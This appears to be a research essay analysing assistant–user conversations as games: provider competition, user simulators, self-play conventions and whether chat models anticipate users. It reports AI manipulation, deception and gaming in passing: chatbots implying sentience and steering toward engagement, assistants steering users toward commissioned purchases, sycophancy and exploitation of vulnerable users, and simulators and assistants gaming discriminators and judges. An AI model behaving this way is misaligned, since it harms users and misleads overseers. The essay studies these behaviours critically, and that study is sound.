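Researchers could test whether a conversation is being steered or is only a feedback loop between user and model by giving one model simulated users who differ only in their opening opinion, and having some of them change their minds midway. A feedback loop is enough to explain conversations that follow the users' opinions, but if the conversations keep returning to the same conclusion whatever the users think, something is steering them there. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reports experiments with people in the US, the UK and India, measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how far people's beliefs and behaviour change. This separation would be useful in such tests because a feedback loop could change a user's beliefs a lot even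 if the model used few manipulative techniques.

The chat logs don't show whether the chatbot steered users towards engagement or only amplified their ideas. Amplification alone should lead to many different delusions, yet all 19 users came to treat the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot implied that it was. Conversations also tended to continue more than twice as long after messages in which either side expressed romantic interest. A policy that steered towards engagement would produce roughly these patterns. But people who talk to a chatbot for months may well wonder about its mind without any steering, and those already absorbed in the conversation may be more likely to express romantic interest. Most participants also came through a support group or press coverage, which could make their stories more alike than those of harmed users in general.

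### Whether competition protects the user

A user who knows exactly how an assistant selects its advice can still lose out. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) called this kind of problem Bayesian persuasion. In it, an informed sender commits to a rule for what to report, and a receiver who knows the rule then decides what to do.

Suppose an assistant's provider earns commission on flexible tickets, which are worthwhile for 30 per cent of trips. The user gains 1 from buying one for such a trip, loses 1 from buying one for any other, and buys if the ticket is at least 50 per cent likely to be worthwhile. An honest assistant would recommend flexible tickets for 30 per cent of trips, for an average gain of 0.3. But the provider can also have it recommend them for another 30 per cent of trips, for which they aren't worthwhile. A recommendation is then right half the time, so the user still follows it.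 Sales double and the user's average gain falls to zero, although she knows how the assistant decides what to recommend and has made no mistake.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends this problem to long conversations with several assistants. The players are a user and the assistants' providers, each with its own interests. Every provider commits to a way of conversing, much as a company does when it releases a model with fixed weights. The user then makes the best use she can of the assistants.

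Their central condition is that some weighted average of the providers' interests comes close to the user's own. Formally, *u* is the user's utility (the value she puts on an outcome), and U₁ to Uₖ are the providers' utilities. There must be weights *w* that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state of the world:

|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

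No single provider's interests have to be close to the user's. If a rival earns the same commission on standard tickets, the average of the two commissions is the same whichever ticket the user buys. The constant cancels that average, leaving only the user's benefit, so ε is zero.

Under this condition, and if a well-aligned assistant could tell the user enough to choose her best action, she does nearly as well in every Nash equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned assistant:

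user's expected utility ≥ utility with a perfectly aligned assistant − 2ε

To prove this, suppose both ticket sellers mislead the user and she does worse than she would with honest advice. If either seller switched to honesty, she would follow the honest advice. The switch would move commission from one seller to the other without changing the total, but it would increase the user's gain, which both sellers also value. At least one seller would therefore be better off switching, so the original situation can't be an equilibrium. Collina and colleagues prove the same bound for a user who tries all the assistants and then uses only the best one, with no further condition on what an assistant can tell her.

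To check whether such averages exist, they gave a language model 100 different prompts for rating films and compared the results with average human ratings. The best weighted average of the results had about 70 to 75 per cent less error than the best single prompt. But they measured average squared error, whereas the condition limits the error for every action and state, so a low average could hide cases where users get hurt. In simulated markets of up to six providers, the user did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and adding a second provider often made a large difference.

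The condition fails when all providers share a bias. Both ticket sellers earn commission only if the user flies, so no choice of weights removes the bias towards flying. Likewise, if every provider profits from approval or long conversations, adding another provider of the same kind does not offset the bias towards flattery.

Collina and colleagues acknowledge other idealised assumptions: the providers reach an equilibrium that is very hard to compute, the user draws correct conclusions from everything she hears, and all users share the same interests. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) drops the last assumption. If assistants can adapt to each user, every user does well in every equilibrium, under a similar condition on the providers' interests. If they can't, some equilibria leave all users with very little. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, by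 contrast, personalisation let the model exploit the 2 per cent. The difference is that users in the market model can judge how much each assistant helps them.

This is probably the hardest assumption to defend. The people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o before its release seemed to like it. If users choose between assistants by how pleasant the conversation is, competition rewards the most pleasing assistant. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) treats competition for audiences as a source of misalignment.

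## The user as the other player: simulated users, real users and self-play

In most training experiments so far, a language model wrote the user's messages, because training takes many thousands of conversations and people are slow and expensive. The assistant therefore learns to do well with a simulated user, and whether it also does well with people depends on how closely the simulated user resembles them.

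### How a program stands in for a user

A user simulator starts from a task description and sometimes a profile of the user. For the Portland booking, the description might specify a Friday flight to Portland, Maine, and the profile might describe an impatient man who writes short messages. The simulator writes "need a flight to portland friday" and the assistant replies. They take turns until the simulator outputs an end marker or the conversation reaches a length limit. A judge, usually another language model, then scores the result. Developers can use the score to compare assistants or as a training reward.

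In the game, the simulator is the user's policy, π₁. The easiest way to get a simulator is to tell an ordinary chat model to play a user. But the model was trained to play the assistant, and it tends to write long, polite and complete messages.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a user simulator on what real users wrote. They had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted in 343,951 WildChat conversations, and trained a base model with 8 billion parameters to write the user's turns. The summaries left out the details, so the resulting model, UserLM-8b, can follow a given task but must generate the wording itself.

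In one of their tests, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. Someone who needed the answer couldn't give it. UserLM-8b stayed in the user's role 94 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, instructed to act as a user, stayed in the role only 39 per cent of the time and otherwise answered its own question.

The choice of simulator also changed the assistant's score. On 65 mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6 per cent when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic, which is plausible, but they had no real users on these tasks to compare it with. UserLM-8b also conveyed only about 76 per cent of the information in each task, against about 85 per cent for GPT-4o, and often added demands that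 weren't in the task, which probably explains some of the 17-point drop.

They also conclude that better assistants make worse simulators, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence. GPT-4o stayed in role less often than the smaller GPT-4o-mini but did better on two of the six measures. It's safer to say that a stronger assistant isn't reliably a better simulator.

### Comparing simulated and real verdicts

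In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) compared simulated users directly with real ones. They collected 909 conversations between 107 paid participants and nine chat models, about half on mathematics tutoring and half on writing a document. Each participant rated the assistant. The researchers then had simulated users talk to the same assistants about the same tasks, and a language model rated those conversations.

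With a plain role-playing prompt, the simulated users wrote about 90 words per message in the tutoring task, while real people wrote about 16. Dou and colleagues then added a profile of each participant, with details such as message length, how the person gave feedback and which mathematical ideas they struggled with. For tutoring, a profile of how the person interacts worked best, and the simulated users' average message length fell to about 24 words.

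The profiles also brought the simulated ratings closer to human ones. Dou and colleagues sorted the conversations into 27 groups by assistant and type of task, and compared how simulated and human ratings ranked them. With the profiles, the rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones) rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. A simulated tutoring conversation cost 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a human one.

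These correlations are useful for choosing between assistants, but they have two limits. GPT-4o extracted each profile from a conversation that the same person had already had, and a developer with a new product has no such transcripts. The averaging also removes a lot of disagreement between people. When two participants wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, they gave it different ratings 79 per cent of the time, and 42 per cent of the pairs differed by more than one point out of ten. In 35 per cent of the pairs who worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, only one person reached the right answer.

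A more faithful game would begin with a chance move that draws a person from a varied population, as the Portland game begins by drawing a city, because there isn't really a single policy π₁ for "the user". The assistant would then have to work out who it was talking to.

### A good player against the wrong opponent

The study by Suh and colleagues gives the clearest evidence of how a poor user simulator affects the assistant trained with it. They trained two assistants in the same way except for the simulator. The first trained with a chat model told to role-play a user, and won only 51 per cent of comparisons with its untrained version. The second trained with a model of the same size that the researchers had fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, and it won 58 per cent. When people compared the two trained assistants directly, they preferred the second 57 per cent of the time.

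Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Another fine-tuned user, new to all assistants | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

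The two trained assistants look equally good in the first row, but they differ by about ten points when the user behaves more like a person. With the fine-tuned user, the advantage over an assistant trained with a slightly improved role-player also grew as conversations got longer. A small early mistake can lead to a situation that didn't come up in training, where the assistant is likely to make another.

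The Portland example shows why this happens. Suppose the simulated user always writes "Portland, Oregon" or "Portland, Maine". The assistant then never sees a bare "Portland" in training, so its reward doesn't depend on how it would handle one. It could finish training with a perfect score and still book Oregon whenever a user doesn't name the state. With those users, booking Oregon earns 4, while asking would earn 9.

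But training with the wrong simulated user explains only part of the results in the table. With the fine-tuned user, the assistant that had trained with the role-player still beat the untrained one by 12 points, yet people had no clear preference between the two. The judges were the same models that had provided the training reward, so the assistant had probably learned to suit the judges as well as the simulator.

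Making the role-player more realistic helped a little. Suh and colleagues gave it real opening messages and then random personality traits, such as impatience. They tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real WildChat users with a checklist for each answer. The untrained assistant satisfied 51.1 per cent of the checklist items. Training with the basic role-player raised this to 53.6 per cent, the two more realistic versions raised it to 56.6 and 57.7, and the fine-tuned user raised it to 61.5. Larger role-players brought no significant gain, but a fine-tuned user with 32 billion parameters raised the score to 64.8 per cent.

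WildBench slightly favours the fine-tuned user, since both draw on conversations with people who chose to use WildChat. The human study avoids this bias because its participants came from elsewhere, but it covered only writing tasks. The benefit may well depend on the task. On WildBench, the results of the two kinds of training differed most in creative writing and role-playing, and did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding, where finding the right answer matters more than handling the user.

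### Simulators from autumn 2026

Fine-tuned user simulators sound like people but often stray from the request they were given. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, used reinforcement learning to reduce this problem. They rewarded their simulator, UserLM-2.0, for conveying the whole task, ending the conversation at the right point, and producing messages that a discriminator, a small network that estimates whether a real user wrote them, rated as likely to be real.

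The discriminator had to keep learning too. When Gul and colleagues froze it, the simulator took only 75 training steps to find a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that fooled it every time. They therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations. The two networks are in effect playing an adversarial game of their own, and the simulator stays varied because the discriminator keeps adapting.

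Gul and colleagues count a simulated conversation as valid if it avoids basic errors, ends properly, conveys at least 80 per cent of the task and passes as human. By this standard, 46.2 per cent of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, against 14.1 per cent for the best simulator released by other researchers, that of Suh and colleagues. Real conversations scored 80.2 per cent. GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model instructed to act as a user, scored 6.7 per cent because its messages were too polished.

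The standard for passing as human is fairly lenient, however, since only one of three detectors has to classify a conversation as human. The strictest detector specialises in a single simulator. On average it gave UserLM-2.0's conversations a 9 per cent chance of being real, down from 25 per cent for the version before reinforcement learning, while real conversations got 96 per cent. The training made the simulator much more useful for complicated tasks, but also easier for that detector to recognise. Validity is also a property of the simulator's own conversations, so it doesn't tell us whether an assistant that trains with UserLM-2.0 will serve people better, which is what Suh and colleagues measured.

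Most of these simulators also lack a payoff, which a player in a game should have. They write messages, and an outside judge decides how well the conversation went. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* partly fills this gap with a simulator that privately rates each reply from 1 to 5 before it writes the next message. An assistant trained on these ratings satisfied 41.4 per cent of WildBench's checklist items, compared with 41.1 per cent when an outside judge provided the reward and 28.8 per cent before training. The difference between the first two is too small to mean much, but dropping the judge cut the computation by more than half.

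The simulator gives only a rough estimate of the user's return. It learned to rate conversations from another language model's guesses about what WildChat users had been thinking. On single conversations from Dou and colleagues' collection, its ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with the human participants' own ratings, which was better than the same base models managed with prompting alone.

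### Letting both sides learn

All of these simulators stay frozen while the assistant trains. Liu and colleagues propose three versions of training in which both players learn.

In the adversarial version, a zero-sum game, one language model plays a hostile user and another plays the assistant. The first gets better at finding questions that the second handles badly, the second gets better at handling them, and with enough training they should approach a Nash equilibrium. Liu and colleagues seem wrong to trace all failures of trustworthiness, including unreliability and unfairness, to an adversarial user. The people who used the flattering version of GPT-4o weren't attacking it, and neither is someone who types "Portland" and gets a ticket to the Portland on the wrong coast.

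In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a game of this kind. Two of them, Yang Liu and Hang Li, had also written the original proposal. An adversarial agent writes prompts that expose a defensive agent's weaknesses. The defensive agent then learns to respond better to those prompts, using feedback from a reward model, and the cycle repeats. Zheng and colleagues prove that this process converges to a Nash equilibrium under what they call mild assumptions, and report that the trained models generalise better.

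This is probably the best case for a second player that learns. A fixed list of test prompts stops being useful once the model handles them all, but a learning adversary can move on to new weaknesses. What counts as a weakness still depends on the reward model, though. If it scores a harmful answer highly, the adversary has no incentive to look for prompts that produce that answer, and the defender has no incentive to stop giving it. The equilibrium therefore solves the problem only as the reward model scores it.

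The cooperative version gives both players the same return. Liu and colleagues suggest training the first player as a "dedicated prompt provider" that learns to add whatever context the assistant needs. This player is a program that sits between the person and the assistant, so the person's intent is still hidden from it. It can't add "Maine" to a request unless it finds out that the person wants Maine.

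The most ambitious version is self-play, where both models improve by playing each other, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing itself. Liu and colleagues call this a more natural route to superhuman ability than having weaker models supervise stronger ones. They leave open what an equilibrium would mean for a language model and whether it would be superhuman.

Self-play worked so well in Go because Go is a two-player zero-sum game, in which an equilibrium policy guarantees its player a minimum return against any opponent. A program that reaches equilibrium by playing itself therefore has this guarantee even against people it has never played. Most conversations with an assistant aren't zero-sum, and the guarantee doesn't carry over to games in which the players need to understand each other.

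Self-play can still help in such games. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), Liao, Tomlin and Klein used Deal or No Deal, a bargaining game in which two players must agree on how to split items they value differently. They changed the scoring to make the game cooperative, mixed or strictly competitive, and repeatedly trained models on the models' own best dialogues. In the cooperative and mixed versions, self-play scores rose more than tenfold, and the models also did better with human partners. The competitive results are harder to interpret, because a model that plays a copy of itself averages zero however skilled it becomes.

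These results are encouraging, though the models are now old. But the total value of the items limits the score, so it could rise tenfold only from a very low start. Much of the gain may come from learning to close a valid deal at all. The rules also define what a deal is, which leaves less room for misunderstanding than in an open-ended chat.

### Two conventions for one request

The Portland example shows how self-play can reach an equilibrium and still produce a bad assistant. Suppose that naming the state lowers the user's payoff by 1.5, because the user has to type more and remember that there are two Portlands. The other payoffs are still 10 for the right booking, −10 for the wrong one, and −1 for a clarifying question.

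In one equilibrium, users never name the state and the assistant always asks, so everyone gets 10 − 1 = 9. A user who named the state would get 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, and an assistant that stopped asking and booked Oregon would average 4.

Another is that a bare "Portland" means Oregon and people who want Maine say so. Seven users in ten get 10 and three in ten get 8.5:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8.5 = 9.55

Again, neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. A user who wanted Maine but didn't say so would get a ticket to Oregon, and an assistant that asked which city the user meant by "Portland" with no state would lower the payoff by 1 without learning anything new.

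If an assistant that learned the second convention is paired with users who follow the first, it books Oregon for all of them and scores 4 on average.

| Assistant's policy for a bare "Portland" | Users who never name the state | Users who name it when they want Maine |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which one | 9 | 8.85 |
| Book Oregon | 4 | 9.55 |

Each policy in the table is the best reply to one kind of user. But with the wrong kind of user, the assistant that asks loses 0.7, while the assistant that books Oregon loses 5. If a share *m* of the people who want Maine say so, asking is worth 9 − 0.15*m* and booking Oregon is worth 4 + 5.55*m*. Booking Oregon is better only when *m* is above roughly 88 per cent.

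Self-play can't find this number, because *m* is a fact about people. Worse, a developer who ran self-play several times and kept the highest-scoring pair would choose the second convention, because it scores 9.55 and the first scores 9.

Two models could do even better with a private code. If "Portland" meant Oregon and "portland" meant Maine, nobody would need to ask a question or name a state, and every booking would earn 10. This code is also an equilibrium, and has the highest return the game allows. But many people type everything in lower case, and 70 per cent of them want Oregon. The assistant would send them all to Maine, for an average return of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4.

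Liu and colleagues seem partly aware of the problem, since they say that developers should carefully initialise and adjust the first player's policy. A developer could start the simulated user from real messages and penalise it for drifting away from them, which would rule out the code with capital letters. But this wouldn't settle the choice between the other two conventions, because people plausibly use both. To deal with that, the developer has to measure how often people who want Maine say so, or train the assistant with a mixture of users so that it learns to ask when it can't tell which convention applies.

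### People don't hold still

Even an accurate measurement of *m* describes users at only one moment, and their aims can change during a conversation. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied real customer-service chats in which businesses such as car dealers wanted users to leave their contact details. They had a language model score each user's interest after every turn, and the score could rise or fall. Of these users, 51 per cent left their details.

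General-purpose models that played these users badly misjudged how many would leave their details. Some models' rates were much too low and others' much too high, ranging from 6 to 80 per cent. An assistant trained with the most compliant simulated users would learn that almost any sales pitch works. Chen and colleagues trained their own simulator to match both the outcome of real chats and the rise and fall of interest during them. It predicted who would leave their details better than the other simulators did.

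A modeller can represent changing aims by making the user's intent part of the hidden state and letting it vary from turn to turn. The assistance game described earlier draws the intent once, at the start. If the assistant's messages can change the intent, the assistant can also raise its return by making the user want something easier to provide.

People can also adapt to the assistant over many conversations, which the simulators don't model. The fine-tuned user that Suh and colleagues trained with imitates people who were writing to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2024, with whatever habits suited those assistants. The other fine-tuned user in the table came from later conversations with different assistants, and the better assistant kept its lead there, so its advantage doesn't depend on one period. But neither simulator changes its habits in response to the assistant it is talking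 to. Dou and colleagues likewise limited their benchmark to single sessions.

Adaptation could repair the mismatch in the Portland example. After one ticket to the wrong state, most people would probably write "Portland, Maine" next time, and user and assistant would settle into the convention worth 9.55. But the wrong booking leaves the user with −10, whereas an assistant that asked would have given her 9. The new convention gives her an average of 0.55 more per booking than asking would, so she needs about 35 more flights to Portland to make up the loss of 19. A user who only flies to Maine never makes it up, because she now gets 8.5 each time instead of 9.

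## Whether chat models anticipate the user's next turn

A strategic player chooses a move based on the reply it expects. A chat model that asks "Oregon or Maine?" isn't necessarily doing this, since it may only have copied the habit of asking such questions.

Evidence on whether a chat model anticipates the user's next turn could show three things. The model may give a high probability to replies a user would plausibly write. Its internal activity may hold information about what this user wants, knows or is like. And the reply it predicts may change the message it chooses to write. Only the third is foresight, since a model could predict replies well without using those predictions when it writes its own turn.

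One way to test for foresight is to change the reply the assistant should expect while keeping the request the same. Suppose the assistant learns that this user never answers questions clearly. Booking Oregon then has a higher expected return than asking, so a player with foresight would stop asking. But a model might also pass this test by following a learned rule about unhelpful users, without predicting the reply. A stricter test would be to find the predicted reply in the network's activity, alter it, and check whether the assistant's message changes.

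### Making the model write the user's turn

In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) tested whether chat models predict the user's reply. After a model answered a prompt, they added the marker that opens a user's turn and let the model keep writing. GLM-4.7, for example, wrote two cover letters and then wrote, as the user, "The concise version is too long. Please shorten it further."

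A turn counted as a genuine follow-up if it reacted to something specific in the conversation. GPT-5.4-mini judged the turns and agreed with human annotators 90.5 per cent of the time. The test covered 11 publicly downloadable models: eight sizes of Qwen3.5, two gpt-oss models and GLM-4.7. The prompts came from five benchmarks, including GSM8K (school arithmetic), IFBench (detailed instructions) and GPQA Diamond (expert science questions).

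The main runs used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 41.6 per cent for the smallest model to 96.8 per cent for the largest, while genuine follow-ups never exceeded 1 per cent. The Qwen models usually copied the original question. The gpt-oss models mostly restated the assistant's answer, and GLM-4.7 often wrote a plan for answering.

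Follow-ups became more common when the software picked tokens at random according to their probabilities. The table shows four of the eight Qwen3.5 models.

| Size (parameters) | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K follow-ups, greedy | GSM8K follow-ups, sampled | IFBench follow-ups, greedy | IFBench follow-ups, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% | 3.0% | 27.7% |
| 9 billion | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% | 2.0% | 36.0% |
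| 27 billion | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 1.0% | 30.7% |
| 397 billion | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% | 9.7% | 43.7% |

Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that the ability is latent in these models. Greedy decoding shows only one very likely continuation, which helps explain the gap between the columns. A model that assigned a 22 per cent probability to a follow-up and the rest to the user pasting the question again could score zero under greedy decoding. The sampled figures are therefore a better guide to what the model predicts, but they are still low. Some of the shortfall may be reasonable, because many people leave after getting a correct answer to a sum, and the judge counted an empty turn as a failure.

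The researchers also cut off roughly the last quarter of each answer. On GSM8K, this raised the rate of follow-ups from 1 to 55 per cent for GLM-4.7 and from 0 to 24 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. The user turns included "Complete your answer." So these two models take account of the answer when they write the user's turn. Qwen3.5-27B's rate stayed at zero. The individual figures may be unreliable, since the paper gives gpt-oss-20b's rate for uncut answers on GPQA Diamond as 20.7 per cent in one table and 1.0 per cent in another.

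Training for collaboration also increased follow-ups. Shekkizhar and colleagues applied the CollabLLM method to the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, using conversations about mathematics problems. Fine-tuning raised follow-ups on IFBench from 1 to 48 per cent, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.9 to 40.3 per cent. Reinforcement learning raised follow-ups only to 10 per cent, but accuracy rose to 67.4 per cent. Neither method trained the model to write user turns. Perhaps learning to help over several turns involves learning how users react, or the training may only have weakened the model's tendency to repeat the question.

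### What a bad user turn leaves open

Fine-tuning and RLHF usually train a chat model to write only the assistant's side of a conversation, so its predictions of the user's turns can get worse without affecting its training score. The model may still keep track of the user when it writes as the assistant. A failure to write a plausible user turn therefore doesn't prove that it has no representation of the user.

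Shekkizhar and colleagues accept this distinction and limit their claims to what the models produce. They argue that if training never taught a model to continue a conversation as the user, that is the gap they want to measure. This is a fair answer for a developer who wants to use the model as a simulated user, but it is less convincing as evidence about foresight. The result also depends on the material, since rates were between 19 and 48 per cent on two collections of multi-turn conversations.

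Success on the test wouldn't establish foresight either, because a network can work out a plausible user turn after it reaches the user marker, without having predicted that turn while it wrote the answer. The test measures how well a model predicts replies by default, which doesn't show whether the model represents the user or plans around the reply.

### Looking for the user inside the network

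*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) looked for information about the user in the activations of the model LLaMa2Chat-13B, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The paper trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to identify the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in synthetic conversations. The probes were right between 94 and 98 per cent of the time.

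In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on the text alone and got 92 to 98 per cent. All the original probes scored within its margin of error. The role-played users had written things that gave their attributes away, so the probes may only have detected the same clues in the activations. Garg concludes that the probes' scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

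Garg's analysis of Othello-GPT, a network trained on move lists from the board game Othello, is an example of stronger evidence. A probe of the network identified whether each square was empty, held by the player to move or held by the opponent with 99 per cent accuracy. A classifier that used who had placed each disc but ignored later flips reached 81 per cent. The network had evidently computed something that wasn't obvious from the moves. A comparable test for chat models would need a fact about the user that the text implies but simple word patterns don't reveal.

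*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) adds an intervention by reading a model's estimate of the user from its activations and writing a changed estimate back. Changing the user's inferred intent changed whether the model refused the same request. This is better evidence of user modelling, because the estimate affects the reply. However, the edit might instead act on refusal directly.

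A model can refuse people who seem malicious without predicting what they will write back, so such refusals aren't evidence of foresight. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on user approval encouraged harmful wishes only in exploitable users, but they too could have done this without predicting the users' replies.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

If chat models look ahead, they should cope well with users who explain what they want bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The simulated user starts by asking how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then reveals at most one further fact per turn. The right answer is 5 hours, because 8 snowballs melt every hour and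 Jay gains only 12. An assistant that answers before the user mentions the melting will say 3 hours.

Laban and colleagues ran 15 models on about 600 instructions of six kinds, including programming, database queries and summaries, with ten runs for each setting. Performance averaged 39 per cent lower when the instruction arrived one piece at a time. When the models got all the pieces at once as a list, they kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

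Most of the loss was in reliability. The researchers measured a model's aptitude by its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and its unreliability by the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16 per cent, while unreliability more than doubled. The models tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and build on their own wrong answers. The two reasoning models in the test did no better. Reasoning models also had trouble in the REVOIR experiments, where they asked too few questions.

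The test didn't penalise early answers. The 2026 version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* explains that a conversation's score is that of its best answer, so a wrong guess doesn't lower the score if the model can recover from it. Answering early may therefore be a sensible policy rather than a failure of foresight, even for a model that expects more information, as with a booking that the user can easily correct.

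The models often didn't recover. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it got all the information at once and 59.1 when it got one piece at a time. When the user restated everything in a final message, it scored 76.6. That message left nothing to anticipate, but the earlier conversation still lowered the score. Models did only about 1 per cent better when warned in advance that information would arrive gradually.

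Newer models have the same problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. They then replayed the conversations with the assistant's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged." On pass-or-fail tasks, this turned 51 per cent of the failures into successes, but also 15 per cent of the successes into failures. The average gain over all tasks was only 0.027, and performance on programming got worse.

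The user's behaviour may also contribute to the drop in performance. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the simulated users are too passive, because they don't correct the assistant's false assumptions. It adds a second model that spells out what the user probably means before the assistant sees the message, which recovered much of the lost performance. GPT-5's score still fell on real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, though the later questions may simply be harder.

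Training can greatly reduce the drop in multi-turn performance. The self-training method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered between 75 and 100 per cent of it. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) rewarded models for correct answers and for holding back an answer when appropriate, which raised performance from 62.6 to 75.1 per cent. A model trained this way may wait because waiting was rewarded in similar conversations, without predicting what the user will add. The multi-turn results therefore don't establish whether models have foresight or model the user.

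### Repeated games and bargaining

Repeated games seem a more direct test, because the other player's next move affects the payoff. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played the prisoner's dilemma over several rounds and never cooperated again after the other player defected once. This could be a strategic threat, but a program following one fixed rule would do the same without predicting anything.

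GPT-4 did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players prefer different options but both want to choose the same one. A simple solution is to take turns, but GPT-4 failed to match a partner who did this. Its behaviour changed when Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the other player's action before choosing. This is some evidence that a written prediction can influence the choice, and it suggests that GPT-4 didn't make full use of such predictions when it wasn't asked for them.

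Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against opponents that moved at random. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving as long as the opponent defected less than 30 per cent of the time. Llama 3 was much less cooperative. The models responded to how the opponent had behaved, which is a simple form of modelling the other player. But cooperation can't influence an opponent that moves at random, so a player that only maximised its payoff would defect every time once it had worked this out. Reciprocity therefore explains the forgiving models' behaviour better than foresight does.

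Bargaining results are similarly ambiguous. In the self-play experiments by Liao, Tomlin and Klein, models learned by imitating their own best dialogues, so they could have picked up good habits without learning to predict replies. In the negotiations that Gemp and colleagues studied, a separate solver did the planning. All the models in these game experiments are old, and current ones may play quite differently.

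### Adding the prediction deliberately

Developers can also make prediction an explicit step. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), the assistant writes a draft, predicts the user's reply, and revises the draft if the predicted reply shows dissatisfaction. It can repeat this up to a fixed limit before the user sees anything. The predicted reply affects what the assistant sends, so the procedure gives the assistant about one turn of foresight, even if the predictions are inaccurate.

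REVOIR also looks ahead, but does so when deciding whether to ask a clarifying question. The assistant in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* predicts reactions only to drafts, and asks clarifying questions without predicting the user's answers. It could predict that a user would object to a ticket to Oregon, but its decision to ask "Oregon or Maine?" would still depend on what it had learned in training.

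## Whether the player is the network or the character it writes

After chat models wrote the assistant's answer, Shekkizhar and colleagues got the same models to write the user's next message by adding only the marker that opens a user's turn. This suggests an objection to the whole two-player description. If one network can write either side, it may be wrong to call that network a player.

In Liu and colleagues' game, the model's policy π₂ covers only the states where the model moves. The network also gives next-token probabilities at the user's states, but the application doesn't sample from them. In the self-play experiments by Liao, Tomlin and Klein, one model played both sides, so in the strictly competitive version of the game the network had no overall stake in who won. Only the individual sides had a stake, and each side consisted of the network plus the text that set out what the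 items were worth to that side.

### A simulator and its characters

*Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a language model to the laws of physics, which determine what happens next and apply equally to a person with plans and to a rock. On this view, a network trained to predict text is a simulator, a general rule for continuing a text, and the characters in the text are its simulacra. A character can have goals that the network lacks. The network will write a villain's clever plan and then the villain's downfall, because stories often follow that pattern.

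janus calls the general principle the prediction orthogonality thesis. It holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. Earlier writers on AI safety had mostly discussed agents that pursue goals, "genies" that follow orders and "oracles" that answer questions. As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains, janus argued that language models are none of these.

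The essay appeared shortly before ChatGPT and is about networks trained only to predict, so part of it applies less well to chat models. For example, janus argues that the network has no training incentive to control its future input, because it never generates text during training. That's true of pre-training, but in reinforcement learning the network does generate text, and in multi-turn methods such as CollabLLM the reward depends on how the user replies.

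*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tests a similar idea in a small experiment. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. Some believe one set of statements, some believe another, and some believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author, and nothing in it identifies which kind. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles and sampled new ones from it.

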